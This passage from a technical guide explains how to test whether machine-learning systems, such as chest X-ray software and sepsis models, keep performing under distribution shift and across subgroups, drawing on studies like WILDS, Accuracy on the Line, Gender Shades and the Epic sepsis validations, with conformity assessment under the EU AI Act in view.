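These figures also don't show how common large drops are, because Koh and colleagues left out data sets without one. On a popular collection of driving scenes, for example, models recognised the kinds of object present about equally well across weather conditions, times and places. Several shifts in Yelp and Amazon reviews caused only modest drops.

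Koh and colleagues also left out a data set of police stops in New York, where the task is to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon has one. Performance differed greatly by race and location, but training a model specifically on the worst-affected groups did not help. They concluded that the records were noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing. An assessor who saw only the differences in scores might have asked for more training data from those groups, which would not have solved the problem.

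### Wild-Time: training on the past

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, built a similar collection for changes over time, again choosing data sets with substantial drops. Its five data sets provide six tasks:

| Task | Measure | Training period | Later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from American school yearbook photographs | Accuracy | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| Land use from satellite images | Accuracy | 58.1 | 54.1 |
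| Return to hospital within 15 days | Accuracy | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Death in hospital | AUC | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Topic of news headlines | Accuracy | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| Subject of research papers from their titles | Accuracy | 53.8 | 45.9 |

The paper's abstract reports an average drop of 20%, but these six drops average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting score.

The result for hospital deaths needs particular caution because the model's inputs include diagnosis codes, a kind of input that Ramadan and colleagues found to leak the outcome. The initial AUC of 0.91 may therefore be too high, and part of the drop could reflect changes in diagnosis coding.

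Performance does not always decline steadily over time. On the yearbook photographs, which run from 1930 to 2013, models trained on pictures from before 1970 did better on those from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986. A good result for last year therefore does not guarantee equally good results for the years before it, and Yao and colleagues report performance in the worst period as well as the average.

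The main test uses one cut-off date. A second version moves through the data, updating the model at each step and testing it on the next few periods. A provider that sells one fixed version needs the main test, but one that plans to retrain its software every year should prefer the second version, because it tests the updates as well as the first release.

### TableShift and WhyShift: tables of data

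Many Annex III systems, such as those for credit, benefits and employment, use tabular data instead of images. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) presents 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks built from public data, each with a statistically significant drop in performance under distribution shift. The drops below are for well-tuned models of a standard type that combines many decision trees.

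| Prediction | What differs in the test data | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A student's next answer is correct | School | 34.5 |
| A borrower repays a home equity loan | Estimated risk level | 22.6 |
| A person on a low income has public health insurance | Disability status | 14.5 |
| A diabetic patient returns to hospital within 30 days | Source of admission | 5.9 |
| A household receives food stamps | US region | 2.4 |
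| An adult is unemployed | Level of education | 1.3 |

Gardner and colleagues found that in-distribution accuracy and the change in how common each answer was together explained 99% of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy. Some of these drops may therefore reflect only a change in how common each answer is. If a lender's model correctly recognises 90% of the people who will repay and 50% of those who will default, its accuracy is 82% when 80% of applicants repay but 70% when only half do. A provider should report the two recognition rates separately to rule out this explanation.

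WhyShift is a collection for studying the causes of such drops. Liu, Wang and colleagues built it from American census data and traffic records for *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023). They used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) to divide each drop into two parts. The method compares a model's errors on the kinds of case that occur in both places. If the model makes more errors on similar cases in the new place, the relation between inputs and answer, P(Y|X), has changed. The rest of the drop comes from a different mix of cases, a change in P(X).

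Liu and colleagues examined 169 pairs of places or periods in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In at least 80% of them, most of the drop came from a change in P(Y|X), the probability of each outcome given the inputs.

Liu and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then applied it in Puerto Rico. Accuracy fell by 10.3 points, and their method attributed 89% of the fall to a change in P(Y|X). The change was especially large for graduates in fields such as business and education. Liu and colleagues suspected language, because these jobs require communication and most Puerto Ricans speak mainly Spanish. When they added each person's level of English to the inputs, the drop shrank to 2.1 points. P(Y|X) had seemed to change because the data lacked a relevant variable. Adding English level brought no significant improvement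 in South Dakota, so the missing variable can differ from place to place.

Reweighting cannot correct test results for a change in P(Y|X), because it adjusts the mix of cases but assumes that P(Y|X) stays the same. A company that tests a recruitment tool in Germany cannot reweight those results to estimate performance in Portugal if the same qualifications lead to different outcomes there. It needs labelled cases from Portugal, though perhaps not many. In the income example, adding 250 people from the worst-affected group to the training data helped more than adding 250 randomly chosen Puerto Ricans.

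The finding may not extend to images. Liu and colleagues expect such changes to be rarer there, because a picture usually contains most of what a person needs to label it. An exception would be a difference in how hospitals define a collapsed lung.

### Special training methods and large pretrained models

Researchers have developed many training methods to prevent these drops, often by penalising a model for treating each domain differently. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared eight of them with ordinary training, which minimises the average error on all the training data. They used DomainBed, their test platform of seven image collections. They held out one domain at a time, gave every method the same tuning effort and trained 45,900 networks.

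Ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 67.0% on the unseen domains. The best special method scored 67.2% and the worst 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute ordinary training's strong result to a larger network, varied alterations of the training images and careful tuning. They allow that the other methods could improve too.

Later comparisons mostly gave the same result. Yao and colleagues tested 13 methods on data that changes over time and found none consistently better than ordinary training. The clearest exception in WILDS was toxic-comment detection, where training that focused on the worst-performing group raised that group's accuracy from 56% to 70%. A provider's statement that it used a "domain-robust" method is therefore poor evidence without test results.

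Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also measured what happens when developers choose their settings using data from the test domain. The average for ordinary training rose from 67.0% to 68.9%, and one special method gained 3.2 points. They do not consider choosing settings this way valid for comparing methods. In a conformity assessment, it would mean using data from the unseen hospital for validation.

Most of these experiments used networks that are small by current standards. Recent results are mixed on whether large models pretrained on huge, more varied collections do better. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift* (2026) tested 15 pretrained models on 15 public mammography data sets from 12 countries and regions. Two models specialised in mammography did best overall, and a general image model was competitive. But further pretraining on a single mammography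 data set did not improve results on outside data, which suggests that variety in the training data matters more than the number of mammography images.

How developers adapt a pretrained model also affects its results. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) adapted four versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, to the camera and satellite data in WILDS. A method that limits how much the model's outputs change during adaptation consistently improved results on both datasets. Cai and Ye report in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) that neural networks for tabular data often perform worse as the data change over time. They attribute part of this decline to how developers split the data for training and validation.

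Contamination is also a concern with pretrained models because WILDS has been public for years. *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization* (2026) trained its networks from scratch on Camelyon17 and iWildCam to avoid bias from pretraining, but a provider that starts from a purchased model cannot do this.

### What a provider can take from these collections

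An assessor would learn almost nothing about the X-ray software from a good score on Camelyon17. The task, patients and equipment are different, and the Camelyon17 data come from only five hospitals in one country. Even a public collection of chest X-rays would be a weak substitute for the provider's own test, because the images would not come from the customers' hospitals.

Public X-rays are still useful for a first check. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) trained models on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, and tested them on ChestX-ray14, which has 112,120 from other hospitals. The two collections differ in disease prevalence, beam direction and image contrast. A developer could run this kind of test in the first weeks of a project and drop a design that fails it.

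The testing method applies to other systems much better than the scores do. A provider can hold out whole hospitals, machines or periods, and report performance on familiar data, performance on unfamiliar data and the gap between them.

### Leave-one-hospital-out testing on the X-ray software

Suppose the provider's 10,000 development films come from five hospitals, with 2,000 films and 100 collapsed lungs from each. It can test its training method like this:

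1. Leave out hospital A, train on the 8,000 films from the other four, and set the alarm threshold using patients from those four. Then test on all of A's films.
2. Divide A's patients into two halves. Train on one half together with 7,000 films from the other hospitals, and test on the other half. Then swap the halves.
3. Repeat both steps for the other four hospitals.

In step 2, a mixed-to-test comparison, each film from A gets a second result from a model trained on the same total number of films, including films of other patients from A. The procedure takes 15 models. The invented results below show sensitivity, and the provider should make the same table for specificity.

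| Hospital | Absent from training | Included in training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| E | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.05 |

Hospitals D and E are both well below the minimum of 0.85, and with 100 cases each this is unlikely to be chance, since the upper limits of their Wilson intervals are 0.80 and 0.82. But they need different remedies. At D, the software works once it has trained on the hospital's films, so something there, perhaps the detector, is missing from the other four hospitals. Adding films from similar hospitals should help. At E, training on the hospital's own films makes almost no difference. The collapses there may be smaller, the films poorer or the labels wrong, so the provider should have radiologists look at the missed cases before it collects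 more data.

The usual comparison, between a held-out hospital and the hospitals used in training, would have made D and E look alike. If we use the "included" column as a rough guide to performance at familiar hospitals, the other four average 0.88 when D is held out and 0.92 when E is held out. The apparent drops would be 0.16 for D and 0.18 for E.

The small gaps at A, B and C mean little, because each is a difference of one to four patients. Training the same configuration again could also change them, as the repeated runs on Camelyon17 and in the German mines showed.

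As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out, leave-one-hospital-out testing assumes that the hospitals in the data and those where the system will be used come from the same wider population. Results from five university hospitals would be a poor guide to performance at small rural ones. If two of the five belong to one company and share machines and radiologists, the provider should leave them out together. Otherwise, when one is left out, the model will still have trained on similar data from the other.

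The provider can repeat the procedure with X-ray machine manufacturers instead of hospitals. To test across time, it should hold out only the latest period. It should also test some combinations, such as new hospitals in the latest year. In the satellite data, Koh and colleagues found that differences between regions appeared only when the pictures also came from later years.

All of this belongs to development, and the finished version still has to pass on the sealed test set.

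### Why a small gap can be misleading

Hospital E has one of the smallest gaps in the table, yet the software misses a quarter of the collapsed lungs there. A gap can be small because the software is robust or because it does badly everywhere. A program that flagged half of all films at random would have a sensitivity of 0.50 at every hospital and therefore no gap.

This happens with real methods too. On iWildCam, one special training method cut the drop in macro F1 between familiar and new cameras from 16.0 to 7.3, but the model did worse on both. Ordinary training scored 47.0 on familiar cameras and 31.0 on new ones, while the special method scored 22.4 and 15.1. Gardner and colleagues likewise found that methods that narrowed the gap on tabular data also lowered in-distribution accuracy. A provider that advertised only the smaller gap would be hiding the model's worse performance.

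The pass mark should therefore apply to the level of performance at unfamiliar hospitals, as in corruption tests. The gap is useful for finding the cause of a weakness and for warning a customer whose machines resemble those at hospital D.

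## Whether test results predict performance at a new site

Most hospitals that buy the X-ray software will not be among the ten that supplied its test films. Using the test results as conformity evidence therefore means inferring how the software will perform at other hospitals from how it performed on films from those ten.

The pass rule concerns average sensitivity, but true sensitivity varies between hospitals, so a test result that is right about the average can still mislead many buyers. If the correlation r is 0.05, the standard deviation between hospitals is about 7 percentage points. Suppose the average is exactly 0.90 and hospital sensitivities follow a beta distribution, a common choice for proportions. About one hospital in five would then have a sensitivity below the minimum of 0.85, and about one in thirty would be below 0.75.

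Even this calculation assumes that the ten hospitals resemble a random sample of all customers, so a provider can't use it to predict performance at a hospital with a new kind of detector. Researchers have therefore looked for a more general link between performance on familiar and unfamiliar data.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) provide the best-known evidence for a link between held-out scores and scores on shifted data, in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, varying the algorithm, settings, amount of data and length of training. They scored each model on held-out data from the training source and on shifted data, then plotted the two scores against each other.

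In many cases the points lay close to a straight line, so a model that did better on familiar data also did better on shifted data. The lines are straightest after a probit transform, Φ⁻¹, which converts accuracy to standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve (50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 97.7% about 2). In the table, R² is the share of the variation in transformed shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

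| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New images collected in a similar way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | The new photographs of Recht and colleagues | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Animal photographs | New cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
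| Animal photographs | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why this happens. Picture the cases of two classes as two round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. At the new site, the distance between the clouds' centres is multiplied by α and their spread by γ, and the centres also move in a random direction. For a classifier that separates the clouds with a flat boundary,

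Φ⁻¹(accuracy at the new site) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy at the old site)

and the approximation improves as the number of dimensions grows. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a model with 95% accuracy at the old site would have about 87.5% at the new one, and a model with 80% would have about 72%.

The theory's weak point is its assumption that the shift is in a random direction, unrelated to what the model has learned. This assumption fails if the software relies on chest drains and the new hospital takes its films before treatment, because the shift then removes the feature the software uses.

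The exceptions include Camelyon17, the WILDS data set of tumour images from five hospitals, which is the data set most like a medical product. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar slides scored anywhere from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread. The fit was also poor for CIFAR-10 images with random noise, with an R² of 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images, which is consistent with the theory.

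Even where accuracy at new sites rises in a straight line with accuracy at familiar ones, the line is more useful for ranking versions of a provider's software than for predicting their performance. Its slope and height differ from one shift to another, and measuring them normally takes labelled data from the new site. If a provider reports 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals and nothing else, its customers can't tell whether to expect 94% or 70%.

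### When a better score means a worse result elsewhere

Higher accuracy on familiar data can also go with lower accuracy at a new site. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained only the last layer of ten networks already trained on Camelyon17. They retrained each network with ten random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. Among the models built from any one network, those with higher accuracy on familiar slides nearly always tended to do worse at the new hospital.

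The models differed little in accuracy on familiar data, so the team trained about 24,000 more with a method that pushes them to rely on different features. These covered a much wider range of scores, and accuracy at the new hospital clearly fell as accuracy on familiar data rose. For some networks, it first rose and then fell. Four of five other data sets also showed inverse patterns to some extent.

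Earlier studies could have missed this trade-off because of how they chose their models. Keeping only those that score best on familiar data discards models that could reveal it. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trends disappeared.

No provider would sell most of those 24,000 models, and Teney and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how common the problem is. But Koh and colleagues found something similar with ordinary networks on the same data, where tuning on the training hospitals' slides raised accuracy at those hospitals but lowered it at the fifth. A provider that picks its final version only by accuracy at the sites it trained on may therefore pick one of the worse versions for its customers. Validation data from an additional hospital would guard against this.

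In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identify memorised wrong labels as one cause of a negative relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data. They used satellite images selected so that the region partly predicted the correct answer, corrupted labels with a probability of 50%, and trained over 400 models. Among models that had memorised the noisy labels completely, those with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy on shifted data. The relation was positive with clean labels, and weaker but still positive when models trained on noisy labels did not memorise them all.

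To fit a wrong label, a model has to use details that have nothing to do with the task, such as the texture of one film's background. Each detail has little effect on familiar data, but when the background changes at a new site, many small effects can add up and reverse the answer. Sanyal and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier, the risk of reversal grows with the number of irrelevant features it uses, provided that the shift moves the classifier's output away from the correct answer on average and the original decision was not too clear-cut. In their simulation, more training data made the problem worse because it also added wrong labels.

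A 50% corruption rate is far higher than a careful panel of radiologists would produce, so the experiment shows that the effect is possible, but not that it is likely in a medical product. The effect matters most for providers that derive labels automatically from old reports. They can check a sample of the labels by hand and stop training before the model fits every case.

### Do the benchmarks test the right thing?

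A third reply concerns the benchmarks behind the upward lines. A spurious correlation is a pattern that helps a model on its training data but not in general, such as the link between chest drains and collapsed lungs. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on such patterns, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading data sets the researchers audited still show the line, so they consider these data sets unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations.

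Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of this research, also uses the chest drain as its example. Suppose drains are equally common in films showing a collapsed lung at the provider's ten test hospitals and at the hospitals that supplied the training films. Software that looks for drains would do well at all of them, and better drain detection would raise every score. The scores from the ten hospitals would appear to confirm one another, although no hospital had tested whether the software could find a collapsed lung without a drain.

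"Misspecified" is too strong for some uses of these benchmarks. If a provider's customers resemble the test hospitals, an upward line describes their situation correctly. The criticism applies when a provider uses the result to claim that its software doesn't depend on shortcuts. To support that claim, the provider needs test data in which the suspected shortcut is absent or reversed. The paper suggests looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break old patterns.

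An average over the new site can also hide the problem. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched shifted data sets for groups of cases on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the data set. According to Jarvis in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another.

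Such a search will tend to find some cases that fit the pattern by chance. The researchers tried to separate the groups from cases that are merely hard, and found that the groups had recognisable content. A provider could use the method to decide which films its radiologists should examine, then confirm any weakness on new films.

### Equal scores from different models

All these studies compare models with different scores on familiar data. A provider can also have several models that score the same on that data but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Random details of training then determine which of these models the developers get.

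D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random starting point. Accuracy on ordinary test images was almost identical across the 50 models, with a mean of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Accuracy on ordinary images gave no useful indication of which models would handle pixelation best.

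The same problem appeared in a system that detects diabetic eye disease. Ten versions of the system differed only in the random seed used in the last stage of training. Their AUC varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. The smaller number of images from that camera type (287 against 3,712) is unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the versions gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their probabilities differed clearly for the new one.

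D'Amour and colleagues found the same in language models. They trained 100 versions of a model that judges how similar two sentences are. The versions' main scores ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90, but the correlation between how strongly a version associated jobs with women and the share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A company that built a recruitment tool this way could get a strongly stereotyped version or a milder one, and could not tell which from the main score.

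In a conformity assessment, shifted tests must therefore use the exact version on sale. Results from an earlier version are not a safe substitute, even if it has the same accuracy on familiar data and differs only in its random seed. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) suggests measuring how many different models fit the same data equally well, and using the result to decide how much to trust a model. A provider could do this in a simple way by training ten copies and comparing them on films from a held-out hospital. If the copies disagree widely, the training data do not determine how the software should treat that hospital's films, and more varied data are probably needed.

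### The pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) shows how a model can score well on data from the hospitals it was trained on for the wrong reason. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, but in only 1.2% from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. The team trained networks on X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and ensured that no patient from these two institutions was in both the training and test data.

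| Trained on | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both together | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | – | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | – | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on their combined films and a much lower AUC in Indiana, but most of this apparent drop comes from an inflated starting figure. Within the two institutions, its AUC was only 0.733 and 0.805. Roughly nine in ten of the pneumonia films came from Mount Sinai, and four in five of the others came from the NIH, so ranking every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, regardless of what the lungs looked like, would give an AUC of 0.861. The jointly trained network had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana.

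A separate network correctly identified the hospital from the film alone for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai films. This shows that the films contain information about their source, but not that the pneumonia network used it. Zech and colleagues provide better evidence that it did, from an experiment in which they sampled 10,000 patients from each source and varied how common pneumonia was. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one source as at the other, the joint AUC was higher than with a balanced sample, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

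The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 films there showed pneumonia. The 95% interval for the NIH-trained network ran from 0.644 to 0.807. Zech and colleagues found no significant drop for the networks trained on a single source, but with so few cases they could easily have missed one.

The X-ray provider would make the same mistake by pooling films from a trauma unit and an outpatient clinic and reporting a single AUC. An assessor should ask for the result within each site, and for the score of a rule that uses only the site where the film was taken.

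### The Epic sepsis model

The pneumonia classifier was a research project, but the same gap has appeared in a product that hundreds of hospitals used. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American company that sells patient-record software, released a model that warns staff which patients are at risk of sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model based on about 38,000 hospital stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the threshold they examined, the model raised an alarm for 18% of patients but missed two thirds of those with sepsis. Across several outside evaluations, the AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic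 Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

A later study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), gives three likely reasons. The model used antibiotics as an input, which doctors often prescribe because they already suspect an infection. Evaluators tested it against different definitions of sepsis, some of them not clinical. The model also generalised poorly between hospitals.

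Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and the 2026 study tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. To compare performance across sites, Wong and colleagues set the alarm threshold at each one so that the model flagged 60% of the sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alarm threshold (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
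| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

These AUCs are in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 and better than the old version's 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites. But every site had first adjusted the new version to its own past patients. The study is good evidence that the model works after local adjustment, but it provides little evidence about how the model would perform at a hospital that installs it unadjusted.

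The threshold row also shows why an AUC is not enough. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, its version would have detected fewer than 60% of cases, perhaps far fewer, with the same AUC. The last row matters because the model gives no usable score in the first hour until a blood count is available, and the study excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. In Michigan, 69.9% of sepsis cases remained, so detecting 60% of those means detecting about 42% of all cases. Early warning may be impossible for some of the excluded patients, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the model would want both percentages.

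In the EU, a provider that adjusts its software for each customer would need to show that its conformity assessment covers the adjusted versions. It could test the adjustment procedure at several hospitals, adjusting the software on data from earlier patients and testing it on data from later ones.

### Silent trials and local checks

A hospital can learn how the software performs there through a silent trial, which means running it on live films without showing anyone the results. The four sites in the 2026 sepsis study did something similar with Epic's old model, which kept calculating scores in the background after they switched off its alarms.

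Suppose a hospital runs the X-ray software silently for three months on 5,000 films, of which 50 show a collapsed lung. If the software finds 45, the Wilson interval for sensitivity is 0.79 to 0.96, too wide to confirm the minimum of 0.85. If it finds only 36, the interval is 0.58 to 0.83, entirely below the minimum, and the hospital knows that something is wrong. A local check this small can catch a large failure like the one at hospital D in the leave-one-out test, but the provider's larger study is still needed.

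The check also depends on finding the cases the software missed. If radiologists review only the flagged films, the measured sensitivity will be close to 1 however many collapses the software misses. The hospital needs a reference that doesn't depend on the software, such as a panel's reading of every film or, less reliably, the original reports.

The accuracy measured in a silent trial may change once staff see the results. The 2026 sepsis study, for example, counted an infection as suspected only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alarm can prompt both orders and so help create the case it predicted. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the new alarms began, which suggests that this effect was small in that study. A silent trial also can't show whether staff would act on the alarms.

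### Real-world testing under Article 60

Article 60 of the AI Act lets a provider test a system in real-world conditions before it is on the market, without using a regulatory sandbox (a test scheme that authorities supervise). The provider must submit a plan to the market surveillance authority and get its approval, which the Act generally treats as given if the authority does not answer within 30 days. The test may last six months and can be extended once, for six more. The people involved must normally give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. Sector rules, such as those on clinical investigations of medical devices, also apply.

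Unlike a silent trial, such a test can show how staff use the results. But it is a reliable guide to later performance only if the hospitals and patients who take part resemble those who follow. The test may miss some of the most serious cases, because patients who arrive struggling to breathe are less likely to be able to consent. Hospitals that volunteer may also have better equipment and more interest in the technology than the average customer. A six-month test from April to September would miss the winter infections that change how other films look. The provider can reduce these problems by recording who did not take part and by choosing hospitals that cover its listed conditions of use.

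### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labelling is the expensive part of any local check, so researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from unlabelled data. The simplest method uses the software's confidence in its readings. If the software is calibrated, meaning for example that readings it gives with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time, its average confidence on a new hospital's films estimates its accuracy there.

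The method assumes that calibration carries over to the new site, but it may not. D'Amour and colleagues found that two versions of an eye-disease model with similar calibration on familiar cameras differed in calibration on a new one. Zech and colleagues found much larger errors. A calibration slope should be 1, but their networks' slopes ranged from 0.047 for the Mount Sinai network on NIH films to 10.4 for the NIH network on Mount Sinai films.

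A second method compares several models with one another. Baek and colleagues, as Sanyal and colleagues mention, extended accuracy on the line to "agreement-on-the-line". The rate at which two neural networks give the same answer on familiar data also predicts how often they agree on shifted data. Where both patterns hold, the two lines have nearly the same slope and offset, so a developer can measure the agreement line without labels and use it to predict accuracy. Suppose pairs of X-ray models give a line with slope 0.8 and offset −0.1 after the probit transform. A model with 95% accuracy on familiar data would then have a predicted accuracy of about 89% at the new hospital (0.8 × 1.645 − 0.1 = 1.22 on the probit scale).

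This estimate is unreliable wherever accuracy on the line does not hold. If all the models look for chest drains, they will agree with one another on untreated patients with collapsed lungs and all be wrong. Accuracy is also a poor measure when the condition is rare. At a prevalence of 1%, software that missed 50% of collapsed lungs instead of 10% would lose only 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, and the estimate could easily fail to detect so small a drop.

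A more basic limit is that unlabelled films show only Q(X), the mix of inputs at the new hospital. If its doctors count a very thin rim of air as a collapsed lung and the training hospitals did not, the films can look the same while the correct answers differ, and no method that uses only the films can detect the difference. This matters even more for systems that use tabular data, where Liu and colleagues found that changes in P(Y|X) caused most of the large drops in performance. A provider can use label-free estimates to decide which hospital to check first, or as one signal in monitoring after sale, but it still needs labelled cases to show that the software meets its minimum there.

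## Checking results for subgroups

Even at a single hospital, an overall score averages over different patients and machines. The X-ray software finds 360 of the 400 collapsed lungs in the provider's test set. The results are less reassuring when the cases are split by type of machine, as shown here with Wilson intervals that treat the films as independent.

| Machine | Collapsed lungs found | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
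|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 316 of 340 | 0.93 | 0.90 to 0.95 |
| Portable | 44 of 60 | 0.73 | 0.61 to 0.83 |
| Both | 360 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.87 to 0.93 |

On portable machines, the whole interval is below the minimum of 0.85. The average doesn't show this because only 15% of the cases come from those machines. Staff mostly use them for patients who are too ill to go to the X-ray room, so the missed cases are mostly in people for whom a delay is especially dangerous.

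### Worst-group performance

A subgroup is a part of the test population that shares a personal trait, a site, a device or a type of case. Worst-group performance is the system's lowest subgroup score, here 0.73. Better results on fixed machines would raise the average but not this score.

The worst-group score is unstable when groups are small. Suppose 400 cases fall into ten groups of 40, and the software's true sensitivity is 0.90 in every group. By chance alone, the lowest of the ten scores would be about 0.82 on average, and at least one group would score below 0.85 about two times in three. Repeating the test would probably produce a different worst group. The provider should therefore report the number of cases and the confidence interval with every group's score.

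The result also depends on how the provider defines the groups. Merging portable and fixed machines into one group raises the lowest group score from 0.73 to 0.90 without improving results for any patient, which is a good reason to settle the groups before the test.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known study of this problem, tested three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. Existing benchmarks were poorly suited to the task. Darker-skinned women, for example, made up only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government collection. The researchers therefore collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned the final skin types on a six-point scale, and the researchers merged these types into two groups, "lighter" and "darker".

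| Error rate (%) | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Looking at sex and skin type separately would have understated the problem. Microsoft's program was wrong for 10.7% of women and 12.9% of darker-skinned people, but for 20.8% of darker-skinned women. The mix of people in a benchmark also affects the overall error rate. If the four combinations of sex and skin type had appeared in the same proportions as in IJB-A, Microsoft's overall error would have been about 2.2% instead of 6.3%.

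Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments could explain the errors by looking separately at the 437 South African members, whose portraits were consistent and about as sharp as the European ones. In this group, Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else, although only about 27 of the members were lighter-skinned women. The researchers do not conclude that skin colour itself caused the errors, since it may go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

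### Groups that nobody recorded

Buolamwini and Gebru knew which groups they wanted to compare, but in medical images the important groups may have no label. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses "hidden stratification" for data containing unrecognised subsets of cases that can affect a model's performance.

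One example is a network trained to find collapsed lungs, among other conditions, in the public ChestX-ray14 collection. A radiologist reviewed its errors and found that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. The radiologist then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set as having a drain or not. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one. Drains appeared in 80% of the cases, so the test mostly measured performance on patients who had already been treated.

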